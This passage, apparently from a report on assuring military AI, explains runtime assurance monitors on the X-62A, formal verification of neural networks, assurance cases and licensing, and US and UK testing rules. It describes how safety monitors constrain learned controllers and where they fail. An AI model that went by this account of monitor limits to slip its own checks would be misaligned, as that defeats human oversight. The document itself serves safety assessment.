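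### Monitors and learned controllers in flight

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues used it to test a runtime assurance system called Guardrails, which enforces limits on altitude, position and g-force together.

Guardrails repeatedly simulates its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along the simulated path, and also checks that the turn ends in a safe state. Call the smaller of these two results H. If H is positive, the aircraft still has a safe way out. Instead of switching abruptly, Guardrails blends the two commands:

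command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βH).

λ is close to 0 far from the limits, where the pilot has control, and rises to 1 at the edge, where H is 0 and the backup has control. The constant β determines how late the system intervenes. If the pilot commands 0 g, the backup commands 2 g and λ is 0.5, the aircraft receives a 1 g command.

Singletary and colleagues prove that this blend keeps the aircraft within its limits whatever the pilot or an AI controller commands. The proof assumes that the aircraft behaves like their model of it. It also assumes that the commands don't jump as the aircraft's state changes, which excludes a controller that switches abruptly between manoeuvres.

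During five flights, a human pilot tried to break the limits. The altitude floor was 18,700 feet, the ceiling was 22,700 feet, and a geofence marked off-limits airspace. Guardrails completed all 14 test points and enforced the altitude limits and the geofence. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the system limited only the commanded g-force and its model of the aircraft's response was too simple. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The system also stepped in relatively far from the floor, which left the pilot less usable airspace.

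By the zero-failure formula, 14 successes alone would support a claim of only about 85 percent reliability, at 90 percent confidence. As with the AIM-9X, most of the assurance comes from a physical model, and the flights check that model. Engineers can build such a model here because it represents the aircraft, not the pilot's decisions.

These flights had a human at the controls. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related filter on a neural network that flew a simulated X-62A. Once tuned, the filter prevented violations of the collision and geofence limits. An earlier safety analysis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), described planned flight tests in which a scripted controller would challenge the monitor, in addition to tests with the network. This is sensible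 because a well-behaved network might never approach a limit, which would leave the monitor untested.

Learned controllers have also flown the real X-62A, including in dogfights against human-piloted F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes how the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The X-62A's protective "safety trips" are much older than the AI. The Air Current reports that they monitor more than 200 limits and were first proven in the late 1990s.

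The Air Force had long prohibited machine learning in such flights because of the high risk and the lack of independent control, according to Edwards Air Force Base. On the X-62A, safety pilots could disengage the AI independently and never had to, but that doesn't show how often the automatic trips activated. A safe flight under a monitor is evidence about the controller and the monitor together. To judge the controller alone, testers need to count the interventions, including those that prevented an accident.

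*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the X-62A still lacked real sensors, contested environments and opponents that do not cooperate. Flights reported in August 2026 added a real sensor, an infrared pod. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents used the pod to carry out 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. The target was a T-38 jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the aircraft followed the AI's commands within limits that its users had set.

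The work is also moving beyond a single special aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent, under human supervision, was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet. Monitors can keep such aircraft above a minimum altitude and away from one another, but they can't determine whether the aircraft being intercepted is an enemy.

### Proving a property of a network

A monitor limits the damage a bad command can do. With formal verification, engineers try to prove beforehand that a network can't produce certain bad outputs. They specify a range of inputs and a condition the output must meet, and a program called a solver searches for an input in that range whose output breaks it. The solver may prove that no such input exists, find one (a counterexample), or run out of time.

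A tiny network shows how a solver can cover infinitely many inputs. The input x is a number between 0 and 2, and the output must never exceed 1.5. Unit 1 gives x, and unit 2 gives x − 1, or 0 if x is less than 1. The output is unit 1's value minus unit 2's.

The solver first makes a rough estimate. Unit 1 is at most 2 and unit 2 is at least 0, so the output is at most 2. This doesn't prove the condition, because the estimate combines values that never occur together. When unit 1 is 2, unit 2 is 1. The solver therefore splits the range. When x is between 0 and 1, unit 2 is 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. When x is between 1 and 2, the output is x − (x − 1), which is always 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1, so the condition holds for every x in the range.

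Researchers often use aircraft collision avoidance as a test case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark based on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft which way to turn. Each network has 300 units in six layers. It takes five inputs describing the encounter between the two aircraft, scores five possible pieces of advice, and selects the one with the lowest score. Engineers might want to prove, for example, that a network never advises a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

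The benchmark applies four such properties to all 45 networks and six more to one network each, making 186 problems. Solvers originally took from seconds to days per problem and failed to finish some. The competition now allows less than two minutes for each. If each of the 300 units can be on or off, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Solvers don't have to check each one separately, because a good estimate often settles a huge number of them at once.

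A proof of this kind covers every encounter in the stated range, including ones no tester would have thought of. It doesn't require knowing why the network recommends one turn over another. But it covers only the advice the network gives for a particular set of inputs. If a sensor reports the wrong position, the network may give advice that is correct for that position but dangerous in reality. To prove that the aircraft will not collide, engineers also have to model how both aircraft move as the advice changes.

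### How far proofs reach

The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The properties that solvers tried to prove also varied greatly.

| Benchmark | Parameters | What solvers try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice meets a condition throughout a range of encounters |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A picture keeps its label if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of the full scale |
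| Indoor camera | 466,000–7.4 million | An object keeps its label if the camera moves slightly, for example by 0.01 mm |
| VGGNet-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | A picture keeps its label if selected pixels, from one to all of them, change slightly |

The vision transformers are far smaller than those in ordinary use. Their designers cut them to two or three layers to make them easier to verify, and the resulting networks label only about 60 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly. The difficulty of verification also depends on the range of inputs being checked. A solver may handle a one-pixel change in a large network, such as the 138-million-parameter VGGNet-16, more easily than a wide range of inputs to a small one. Even so, the largest language model that He and colleagues audited has 7.6 billion parameters, 55 times as many as VGGNet-16.

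In the main track, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. It won again in July 2026, in a competition that included the small vision transformers and VGGNet-16. The report on that competition, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), still calls neural network verification an open problem.

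Solvers are programs and can have faults too. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and none for running out of time, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. In the 2025 main track, the winner had no wrong answers under the strict rules. Of two other established programs, one had five results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the other had two. A program that relies on sampling had 55. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

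Rounding causes problems here as well. In 2025, organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while networks run on computers that round. The organisers now recheck each counterexample in one fixed software environment. This makes the scoring repeatable but doesn't show what will happen on a different chip. A weapons buyer would therefore want the proof to leave some margin, or to account for rounding on the weapon's own computer.

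For a target detector, the harder problem is stating what to prove. The collision-avoidance networks receive quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can describe a dangerous encounter as a range of numbers. Nobody can describe all pictures of tanks this way. Researchers instead take a particular picture and prove that small changes to it won't change the detector's label. Even a thousand such proofs don't cover a new picture of a tank unless it is nearly identical to one already checked.

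Some researchers get around this by attaching a second network that generates pictures. In one benchmark Kaulen and colleagues describe, the generator draws a vehicle at a given distance, and the solver checks whether the original network estimates that distance correctly. The range of inputs then has a physical meaning again, because it consists of distances and a few numbers that vary the scene. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can draw, and these, like a simulator's scenes, may not match reality.

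### Promises of guarantees

Supporters of proof sometimes claim much more for it. In Defense One's *The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof* (2025), the former White House cyber officials Anjana Rajan and Jonathan Ring argue that testing can't cover every battlefield, but a proof guarantees that a system behaves as intended even in unforeseen conditions. Their main evidence is a DARPA programme that used proofs to secure a quadcopter's flight software, after which expert teams tried and failed to hack it.

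Rajan and Ring are right that a proof can cover cases nobody imagined, as the collision-avoidance proofs do, but only if those cases satisfy the proof's assumptions. Their example, a quadcopter, is also easier to verify than a learned target detector, because engineers wrote its software and could specify what it should do. The Department of Defense is more cautious. It recommends formal verification for safety-critical functions, but warns that it can take too much computing for large systems and may not suit systems that interact with the physical world in complex ways.

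In June 2024, DARPA invited proposals for ways to assess AI that would allow mathematical guarantees about its capabilities (DARPA, 2024). DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* describes the resulting programme, which tests the hypothesis that mathematics combined with better measurement can establish what an AI system can do, when it will fail, and why. DARPA argues that current tests resemble quizzes for people, and that there is no reason to expect a system to answer reworded questions the same way. It therefore wants guarantees that extend beyond the questions in the test.

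The programme is still at an early stage. In December 2025, the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to build an evaluation framework for it (Kitware, *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, 2025). The programme's manager, Patrick Shafto, gave a conference talk about its first year in 2026. The talk's summary (Shafto, in *Combining theory and benchmarks*) mentions promising approaches but states that there is now "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment".

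Guarantees that hold with a stated probability may be easier to obtain than full proofs. One program in the 2025 competition offers conformal prediction, which uses a sample of the network's outputs to calculate a range that will contain a new output with, say, 95 percent probability. It works better on large networks than exact methods do. But the guarantee, like a count of passed tests, applies only to the mix of conditions in the sample.

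### Limits that no instrument can measure

A monitor can enforce limits on a drone's altitude, position and speed because instruments measure those quantities directly. A rule never to attack a school is harder to enforce because no instrument measures whether a building is a school.

If the commanders have a map of schools, they can turn the rule into a geofence around each one. This works as long as the map is correct, but it won't protect children whose classes have moved to a warehouse. Without a map, another learned system has to recognise schools from the drone's pictures, and it has the same problems as the first.

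A second detector may still help. Suppose each detector mistakes one school in 20 for a military building. Both will misidentify the same school in one case in 400 if their errors are independent, but in one case in 20 if they fail on the same pictures. As with Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, developers can't assume independence and would have to measure how often the two fail together.

The Department of Defense acknowledges part of this difficulty in its guidebook, which calls it "a significant challenge" to determine a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. The guidebook also notes that the monitor adds complexity and needs its own verification. But its claim that runtime assurance ensures ethical deployment by enforcing predefined constraints is too strong, because many of the constraints that matter ethically concern what a target is.

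Runtime assurance also needs a safe action to fall back on. An aircraft can level off or turn away, but for a ship's air-defence system, neither firing nor waiting is always safe. If it holds its fire when in doubt, it may let a missile through.

Defenders of the method reply that a monitor can make a system safer without modelling how it works internally. The guidebook points out that a monitor can watch the overall behaviour of a system with opaque components, detect anomalies, and work with any algorithm that fits its interface. Testers can also try more dangerous scenarios when a monitor will catch the failures. This is a strong argument for using monitors to prevent collisions and straying out of bounds, which are serious hazards. The argument is weaker for preventing attacks on mistaken targets, because every quantity the monitor measures can be the same for an attack on a school as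 for an attack on a barracks.

Commanders can sometimes avoid the problem by making the judgement themselves in advance. For example, they might confine an armed drone to a stretch of sea that they have checked is clear of civilian ships. The monitor then only has to keep the drone, and any weapon it releases, inside that area. The drone's software doesn't have to tell a warship from a ferry unless a ferry enters the area.

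## Building a case from several kinds of evidence

A commander who confines an armed drone to an empty stretch of sea depends on the survey that found no civilian ships there, the monitor that keeps the drone inside the area, and the flights that tested the monitor. None of these is enough alone. An assurance case sets out how such evidence together supports each conclusion, so that a reviewer can see any gaps in the reasoning.

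### Claim, evidence and argument

The method began in safety engineering. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) describes its three parts: an explicit claim about the system, evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument that connects the two. The evidence may concern how developers built the system or what the finished product does. Assurance 2.0, a newer version, adds side claims, which justify a step in the argument, and defeaters, which record doubts about it, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

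Suppose an aid marks tanks in drone video so that an analyst can look at them more closely, and its developers want to claim that analysts can rely on it to find tanks. The Pentagon's guidebook on autonomous systems doesn't cover decision aids that take no physical action, but the method works for them too. The developers might divide their claim into four smaller claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
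|---|---|---|
| The aid marks at least 95% of tanks in the kinds of scene tested | 59 independently chosen scenes with one tank in each, and no tank missed | The figure applies only to that mix of scenes |
| It does as well in scenes nobody tested | Scenes that separate tanks from their usual surroundings, simulation, and experiments on the network's internal values | The network may use a clue that nobody suspected |
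| A monitor switches the aid off when the picture is too dark or the drone too high | The monitor's readable code, and tests with bad inputs | Some unsuitable conditions can't be measured |
| Analysts notice most of the aid's mistakes | Trials in which testers plant mistakes | Tired analysts may notice fewer in war |

A full case would also cover false alarms. Scenario results alone can support the first sub-claim but not the second. Suppose crews on the test range always drive their tanks across soft ground, so every tank has fresh tracks behind it. An aid that responds to the tracks would pass all 59 scenes, and another 500 from the same range. Testers could detect this by filming a few tanks on a tarmac road and a few sets of tracks with no tank.

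### Narrowing the claim

The developers can make the case easier to defend by claiming less. For example, they could claim that version 3.2 of the aid, running on the drone's own computer, marks at least 95 percent of uncamouflaged T-72 and T-80 tanks in daylight video. The claim would cover only video that one named camera takes from 1,000 to 2,000 metres above farmland in one named province, and it would hold only until 30 September 2027.

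| Restriction | Assumption that the developers no longer have to defend |
|---|---|
| Named camera and altitude | Pictures from other lenses and distances make no difference to the network |
| Named province, farmland and daylight | Results carry over to desert, snow, towns and night |
| Two types of tank, without camouflage | The aid recognises other vehicles, or tanks under nets |
| Version and computer | Retraining the network or changing the chip has no effect |
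| Expiry date | Enemy tactics and the landscape stay the same indefinitely |

Testers can now draw their 59 scenes from the conditions that the claim describes, so the mix of scenes in the tests is close to that in actual use. But the commander cannot use the aid if the fighting moves to the next province.

Even with these restrictions, the question about tracks remains open, because an enemy who parks on a road in that province on a clear day is within every limit in the claim. The developers still need evidence about what the aid responds to, although they have fewer kinds of scene to consider.

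### What the Pentagon means by "end-to-end"

In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends combining evidence from many methods into one assurance case, because no single method produces enough. It calls this the "end-to-end autonomy test and evaluation process". Evidence collection begins when officials write the requirements and continues after the system enters service. The name is confusing because end-to-end scenario tests supply only part of that evidence.

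The methods differ in breadth and accuracy. Simulations that run faster than real time can cover trillions of scenarios, but only by simplifying them. Exercises with real crews are accurate but cover very few scenarios. Formal analysis can guarantee that an algorithm or design has a particular property, within the limits of the mathematical model.

Testers therefore alternate between broad methods and accurate ones. They might start with just the camera and the tank detector, and run a large batch of simulated scenes to find where the detector nearly always succeeds, nearly always fails, or gives mixed results. They then use their expensive live flights to test the conditions with mixed results, since they learn little from a flight whose result they can predict. If the flight results differ from the simulated ones, the testers look for the flaw in the simulation, fix it and run the batch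 again. They add components and repeat the cycle until they are testing the complete system in a realistic exercise. Finally, they assemble the results into a case for the official who decides whether to certify the system. If the system carries a validated runtime monitor, the Department accepts weaker evidence about the AI itself.

Under this plan, testers use the simulation to decide which conditions are easy. If it is wrong about some of them, testers may never fly in those conditions and discover the error. They could guard against this by reserving some flights for "easy" conditions chosen at random. If the detector would fail on one in ten such flights, 30 of them would have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one failure.

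Several kinds of evidence are also worth less if they share a flaw. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines this problem in software that AI models write, test and defend. It cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. The models often failed together, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs had, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

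The makers of the tank aid could have the same problem if the training data, the simulator's textures and the test scenes all came from one picture library. Three favourable results would then provide little more evidence than one. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Department give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools. Sharing tools would avoid duplicated work, but a flaw in a common tool could mislead the contractor and the government's testers in the same way.

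### Licensing one task at a time

Officials who receive an assurance case can approve the system for particular tasks only, which is called task-based certification. They withhold approval for tasks where the evidence is insufficient and approve more tasks as the evidence grows. The Department compares this to the graded qualifications that people earn in training.

Tate and colleagues proposed a similar scheme in 2016 and compared it to a driver's licence. An ordinary licence doesn't allow its holder to drive a bus, and it isn't proof beyond all doubt that the driver is safe. In their example, a reconnaissance drone plans its own flight path. High winds push it off course and spoil its speed estimates, which is dangerous near trees and utility poles. The first licence covers light winds over flat terrain. Later ones add either heavier winds or obstacles, but not both, and only the last covers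 general operations. A separate step for the combination is sensible because a learned system can handle each difficulty alone but fail when they occur together.

The method suits tasks with a clear measure of success better than tasks without one. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* reports on a US naval aviation meeting in June 2021 that used aerial refuelling as its example. An unmanned aircraft has to connect with a drogue, a basket at the end of a fuel hose, and it is easy to see whether it has done so. Success is harder to measure when a system has to choose which of several enemy positions to watch, and the Department acknowledges that judging complex decisions involves some subjectivity.

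### Nobody inspects a pilot's brain

Some engineers take the comparison with people further. In Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, Mark Roboff, who chaired an international committee on certifying AI in aviation, proposes treating neural networks like pilots. He argues that examiners trust a pilot because of ground school, flight training and the check flight. They don't attach wires to the pilot's head during the check flight, and wouldn't understand the readings if they did. For a neural network, representative training data would replace ground school, and demanding simulations and test procedures would replace the check flight. Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*, reports a similar call for a national driving test for self-driving cars.

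Roboff is right that people can have good reason to trust a pilot without inspecting the pilot's brain, so trust doesn't always require inspection. But a check flight lasts a few hours, and it is informative because the examiner already knows a lot about the candidate.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman identifies some of that knowledge in *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020). Before the road test, candidates show a birth certificate, which proves that they are human and, in much of the United States, at least 16. Society takes this as a sign that they can handle ambiguity, notice when a situation has become unpredictable and take more care. The test doesn't include a burst tyre or failed brakes, because the examiner assumes that a reasonably mature person will work out what to do. Similarly, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved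 for Qualified Pilots*, a 2020 thesis, describes military pilots' qualification as largely a matter of trust in their decisions in abnormal conditions.

Examiners can assume this because people are built alike and grow up in the same physical world, so experience with earlier pilots applies to the next one. Aviation also has a century of experience with human error, and instructors design training around known problems such as fatigue and disorientation. But two networks from the same training procedure can have equal scores and follow different rules. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* advises engineers to treat AI as an algorithm and not as a human, partly because AI's malfunctions differ notably from a person's, even when it does a person's job.

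Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose 100 drones each have a 1 percent chance of misreading a situation. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten or more get it wrong is less than one in ten million. If all 100 run the same network and receive nearly the same input, there is a 1 percent chance that they all get it wrong. The expected number of errors is one in both cases, but only the second carries a serious risk of losing the whole force at once. Buying different models gives only limited protection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models make similar mistakes, especially if they are large or come from the same company.

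Self-driving taxis are a civilian example. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles because it could cause them to pass stopped school buses with flashing red lights, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, knew of 20 incidents that school year. In December 2025, a power outage in San Francisco caused a different kind of common failure. Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the taxis handled 7,000 dark traffic signals but occasionally asked for confirmation before proceeding. So many asked at once that the company was slow to respond, and stalled taxis blocked traffic.

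Identical copies also have advantages. A developer can correct all of them faster than anyone could correct every pilot's habits. Waymo, for example, told ABC7 News that all its vehicles had received a software update by 17 November 2025 (*Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas*). Evidence about one copy of a network also applies to every other copy in the same configuration, whereas each pilot must pass a separate check flight. Testers can run that copy through a million simulated flights and repeat any of them with one detail changed.

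The differences between people and networks are therefore a strong objection to a short examination for AI, but not to licensing AI on its behaviour. Testers need far more behavioural evidence than a check flight provides, and they have to choose it to expose wrong rules. They will learn more about how networks fail as the systems are used, if each new version is similar enough to the last for the old record to apply. More experience won't stop identical copies from failing together, so commanders also need to limit how much depends on a single model.

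### Evidence from service

Some tasks are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly. Porter and colleagues suggest assessing AI systems for these tasks the way hospitals assess newly qualified doctors, who do low-risk work under supervision while senior doctors ask what they would do in harder cases. In their example, an autonomous fighter can carry out several kinds of mission, but testers first certify it only for reconnaissance. On those missions, it also records when it would have made an electronic attack. If evaluators judge these "shadow" decisions good enough, officials can allow electronic attacks, at first with a human approving each one.

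Shadow decisions come from real conditions and put nobody at extra risk, but the aircraft never carries them out, so evaluators can't see how the enemy would have reacted or how the aircraft would have handled the reaction. Peacetime patrols also provide little evidence about decisions under fire. Evaluators can review shadow decisions only if the aircraft has the instruments to record them.

A system can get worse after approval even if nobody changes it, because its surroundings change. For example, the enemy may repaint its tanks, or farmers may harvest the crops around them. To check for such drift, analysts might re-examine stored video of 100 tanks each month. If the aid misses no more than the permitted 5 percent, they should find about five misses or fewer, so they might decide to investigate if they find ten or more.

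| True share of tanks missed | Chance of finding ten or more misses in a month |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 15% | 94% |

If the share of missed tanks doubled to 10 percent, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that the check raised no alarm for two months in a row. The analysts also can't count tanks they overlooked themselves.

The Department expects testing to continue after acceptance, partly because many of the most serious failures are too rare to appear beforehand. It recommends monitoring and red-teaming systems in service. The monitoring also needs checking. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787, whose developers built a test for misaligned packets of transponder data into the routine that handled them. They set no standard for the routine and didn't monitor it, so they didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took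 to recover.

An approval should also state what ends it. For the tank aid, that could be a new software version, a different camera, a move to another province, ten misses in a monthly check, or the expiry date. For automated driving, the University of York holds that any change to the function or its environment means starting the tests again. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* leaves more to judgement, asking states to decide when changes have in effect produced a new weapon and when only some components need new tests. An assurance case makes this easier to decide because reviewers can trace which sub-claims a change affects. For example, a new camera undermines the evidence about pictures, but perhaps not the trials of how analysts handle mistakes.

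A system that keeps learning in the field changes too often for a full review after every change. Porter and colleagues advise against such systems but suggest checks at several levels if the armed forces buy them anyway. Units would regularly run simple diagnostics on critical behaviours, an expert would run more detailed ones less often, and the programme would formally test each upgrade. An expiry date is a cruder safeguard because it isn't tied to any change in the system, but it forces a review even if everyone has overlooked the changes that should have prompted one.

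### How an assurance case can mislead

People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) acknowledges that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already believes. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but most join only towards the end.

A safety case can miss the dangers it is meant to identify. In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers and officials had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

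*Assurance 2.0* proposes that developers search systematically for defeaters and record them in the case with their answers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a video in which the aid marks a tractor's tracks as a tank. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the discovery that the developers chose the test scenes themselves. The templates also include the possibility that personal bias has affected the case. Developers can also write a counter-case, which argues that the top claim is false. A team assigned to argue that the Nimrod was dangerous would at least have had a reason to look for places where fuel could reach hot pipes.

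Developers have to resolve the doubts recorded in a case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a published outline of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The outline includes the claim that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day. It also includes a defeater, a recorded reason to doubt that claim, but doesn't explain how developers will resolve it. They have to refute such a doubt, reduce it, or persuade whoever approves the system to accept it as a remaining risk. If they can't do any of these for a significant doubt, the case has failed.

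The total remaining doubt is also hard to estimate, as the Department acknowledges. Suppose reviewers are 95 percent sure of each of the four sub-claims about the tank aid. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or 81 percent. If at most one can be false, the chance is 80 percent, and if all are false whenever one is, it is 95 percent. With ten such sub-claims, the range is from 50 to 95 percent. A reviewer who doesn't know how the doubts are related can't choose a figure within that range.

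Confirmation measures can at least show which evidence deserves the most weight. One of them, named after the economist John Maynard Keynes, is

log [P(claim given the evidence) / P(claim)].

Suppose reviewers think it 60 percent likely that the aid responds to tanks and 40 percent likely that it responds to their tracks. The 59 scenes with tracks would turn out the same either way, so the probability stays at 60 percent and the measure is zero. Testers then film three more scenes, each with a tank on a road and no tracks, and the aid marks all three tanks. An aid that responds to tanks would do this about 86 percent of the time, while one that responds to tracks, and marks only a tenth of tanks without them, would do it one time in 1,000. The probability rises to 99.9 percent, so these three scenes contribute more to this sub-claim than the other 59.

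The 60 percent is still somebody's judgement, and the calculation assumes that tracks are the only alternative explanation. If the aid responds instead to the shadow of the gun barrel, three tanks on a sunny road would give the same result.

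## What defence ministries require, and what they do

Officials who judge a case like the one for the tank aid work under written rules. The most specific American rules are in *DOD Manual 5000.101*, which DOT&E issued in December 2024 for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Since then, the Pentagon has cut most of DOT&E's staff and told its forces to adopt new AI models within a month of their release.

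### What the American manual requires

The manual deals with many of the difficulties that learned systems cause for testers.

| Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Testers hold back a dataset that developers never see, including conditions absent from training | A system may do well only on familiar data |
| Testers evaluate the AI model together with the rest of the system and its operators | Parts that pass separately may fail together |
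| Testers consider what happens when developers compress or convert the model for other hardware | The same model may behave differently on another computer |
| Testers develop a rationale for the system's performance across the full range of conditions | Tests can cover only a tiny part of that range |
| Programme managers state in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding | Updates and changed surroundings make old results unreliable |

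Under the first requirement, developers train the model on one dataset, tune it with a second and share a third with the testers, who keep a fourth to themselves. If developers retrain a detector until it scores 95 percent on the shared pictures, they may have partly fitted it to those pictures, and testers can use the withheld set to check whether it does as well on others. But this check can't expose a shortcut that works in all four sets, such as identifying tanks by the fresh tracks behind every one of them on a test range. As a partial remedy, the manual suggests measuring whether features occur together in the test data as they do in the field.

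The requirement for a rationale is the most demanding, because testers can meet it only by inferring from a small sample of conditions. The manual doesn't specify how strong that inference must be, and it leaves test agencies to define their own criteria for adequate testing.

The manual contains the Pentagon's most specific rules for testing AI. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a system on labelled examples, such as pictures marked "tank". Until test procedures mature, it excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and generative AI, the kind of AI the Pentagon is adopting fastest. General rules on operational testing still apply to a staff agent built on a language model, but the manual has no procedures for testing one.

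The manual appears to still be in force. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* lists it with no amendments, and the latest change recorded in that list dates from 10 July 2026. (The administration has called the Department of Defense the Department of War since September 2025.) The department told GAO that it planned to revise its weapons-testing policies by the end of 2026, but this manual may not be among them.

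### Whether testers must find out how a system works

The manual calls for some evidence about how a system reaches its outputs, but sets no standard for that evidence. It lists interpretability, the degree to which people can interpret a model's decisions, as one factor that should inform testers' judgement of a system. Testers must also examine how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it operates outside the conditions it was designed for.

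Suppose a detector finds 97 percent of targets and nobody can say which features it uses. Testers could report that it is highly effective and hard to interpret. The manual does not say that being hard to interpret should keep the system out of service or limit where commanders use it.

The provisions on access may matter more in practice. Testers are to help write contracts that give them the developer's training data, the model's design and its trained weights. The stated purpose is to check the developer's performance results, but testers who have the weights can also use probes and swap internal values. Porter and colleagues found that contractors have shut testers out before by making proprietary claims, so a programme that doesn't negotiate access before it signs the contract might not be able to buy it later.

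### The British rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its main directive on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. The directive puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in a 2022 policy. One of them, "understanding", requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways to make this possible. The ministry accepted in the same policy that complete transparency about how every system works is neither desirable nor practicable.

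The American manual has a similar principle, "traceable", which requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how developers built it. Both ministries leave open how much understanding is appropriate. An analyst may need to know only the conditions in which a detector tends to fail, whereas an engineer investigating a failure needs to know what caused it.

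The two countries differ more in the form of the evidence. British military suppliers have long had to produce a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. DOD Manual 5000.101 requires test plans, datasets and reports, but not an assurance case. The Pentagon recommends one only in its September 2025 guidebook, which is advisory. The British approach makes gaps in the reasoning easier to see, although the Nimrod's safety case still missed the main dangers. Neither country bans a detector merely because nobody can explain how it works.

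### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to reduce its workforce and eliminate any functions that were redundant or not required by law. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order cut this to 30 posts. The number had risen to 45 by January, according to figures GAO published in June 2026.

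The list of programmes that DOT&E oversees also shrank, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, but the number of programmes per authorised post rose from about two to nearly four. This measure is crude because the posts include administrators, but action officers, who assess individual weapons, also told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that weapons with undocumented shortfalls would reach troops.

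Two of the changes are especially relevant to AI. One of the directorates that the reorganisation eliminated handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The Pentagon also stopped work on DOT&E's support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the office's test data, and DOT&E's access to those data was disrupted for about two months. Testers of learned systems need at least as much statistical help as the institute's analysts gave with the AIM-9X.

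These figures don't show that any particular weapon went untested. The armed services' own test organisations conduct operational tests, and DOT&E reviews their plans and results. Programmes left the list for reasons including cancellation, mergers and completed testing. Military Times points out that GAO identified a risk but did not confirm a case of a fielded weapon with an undetected fault.

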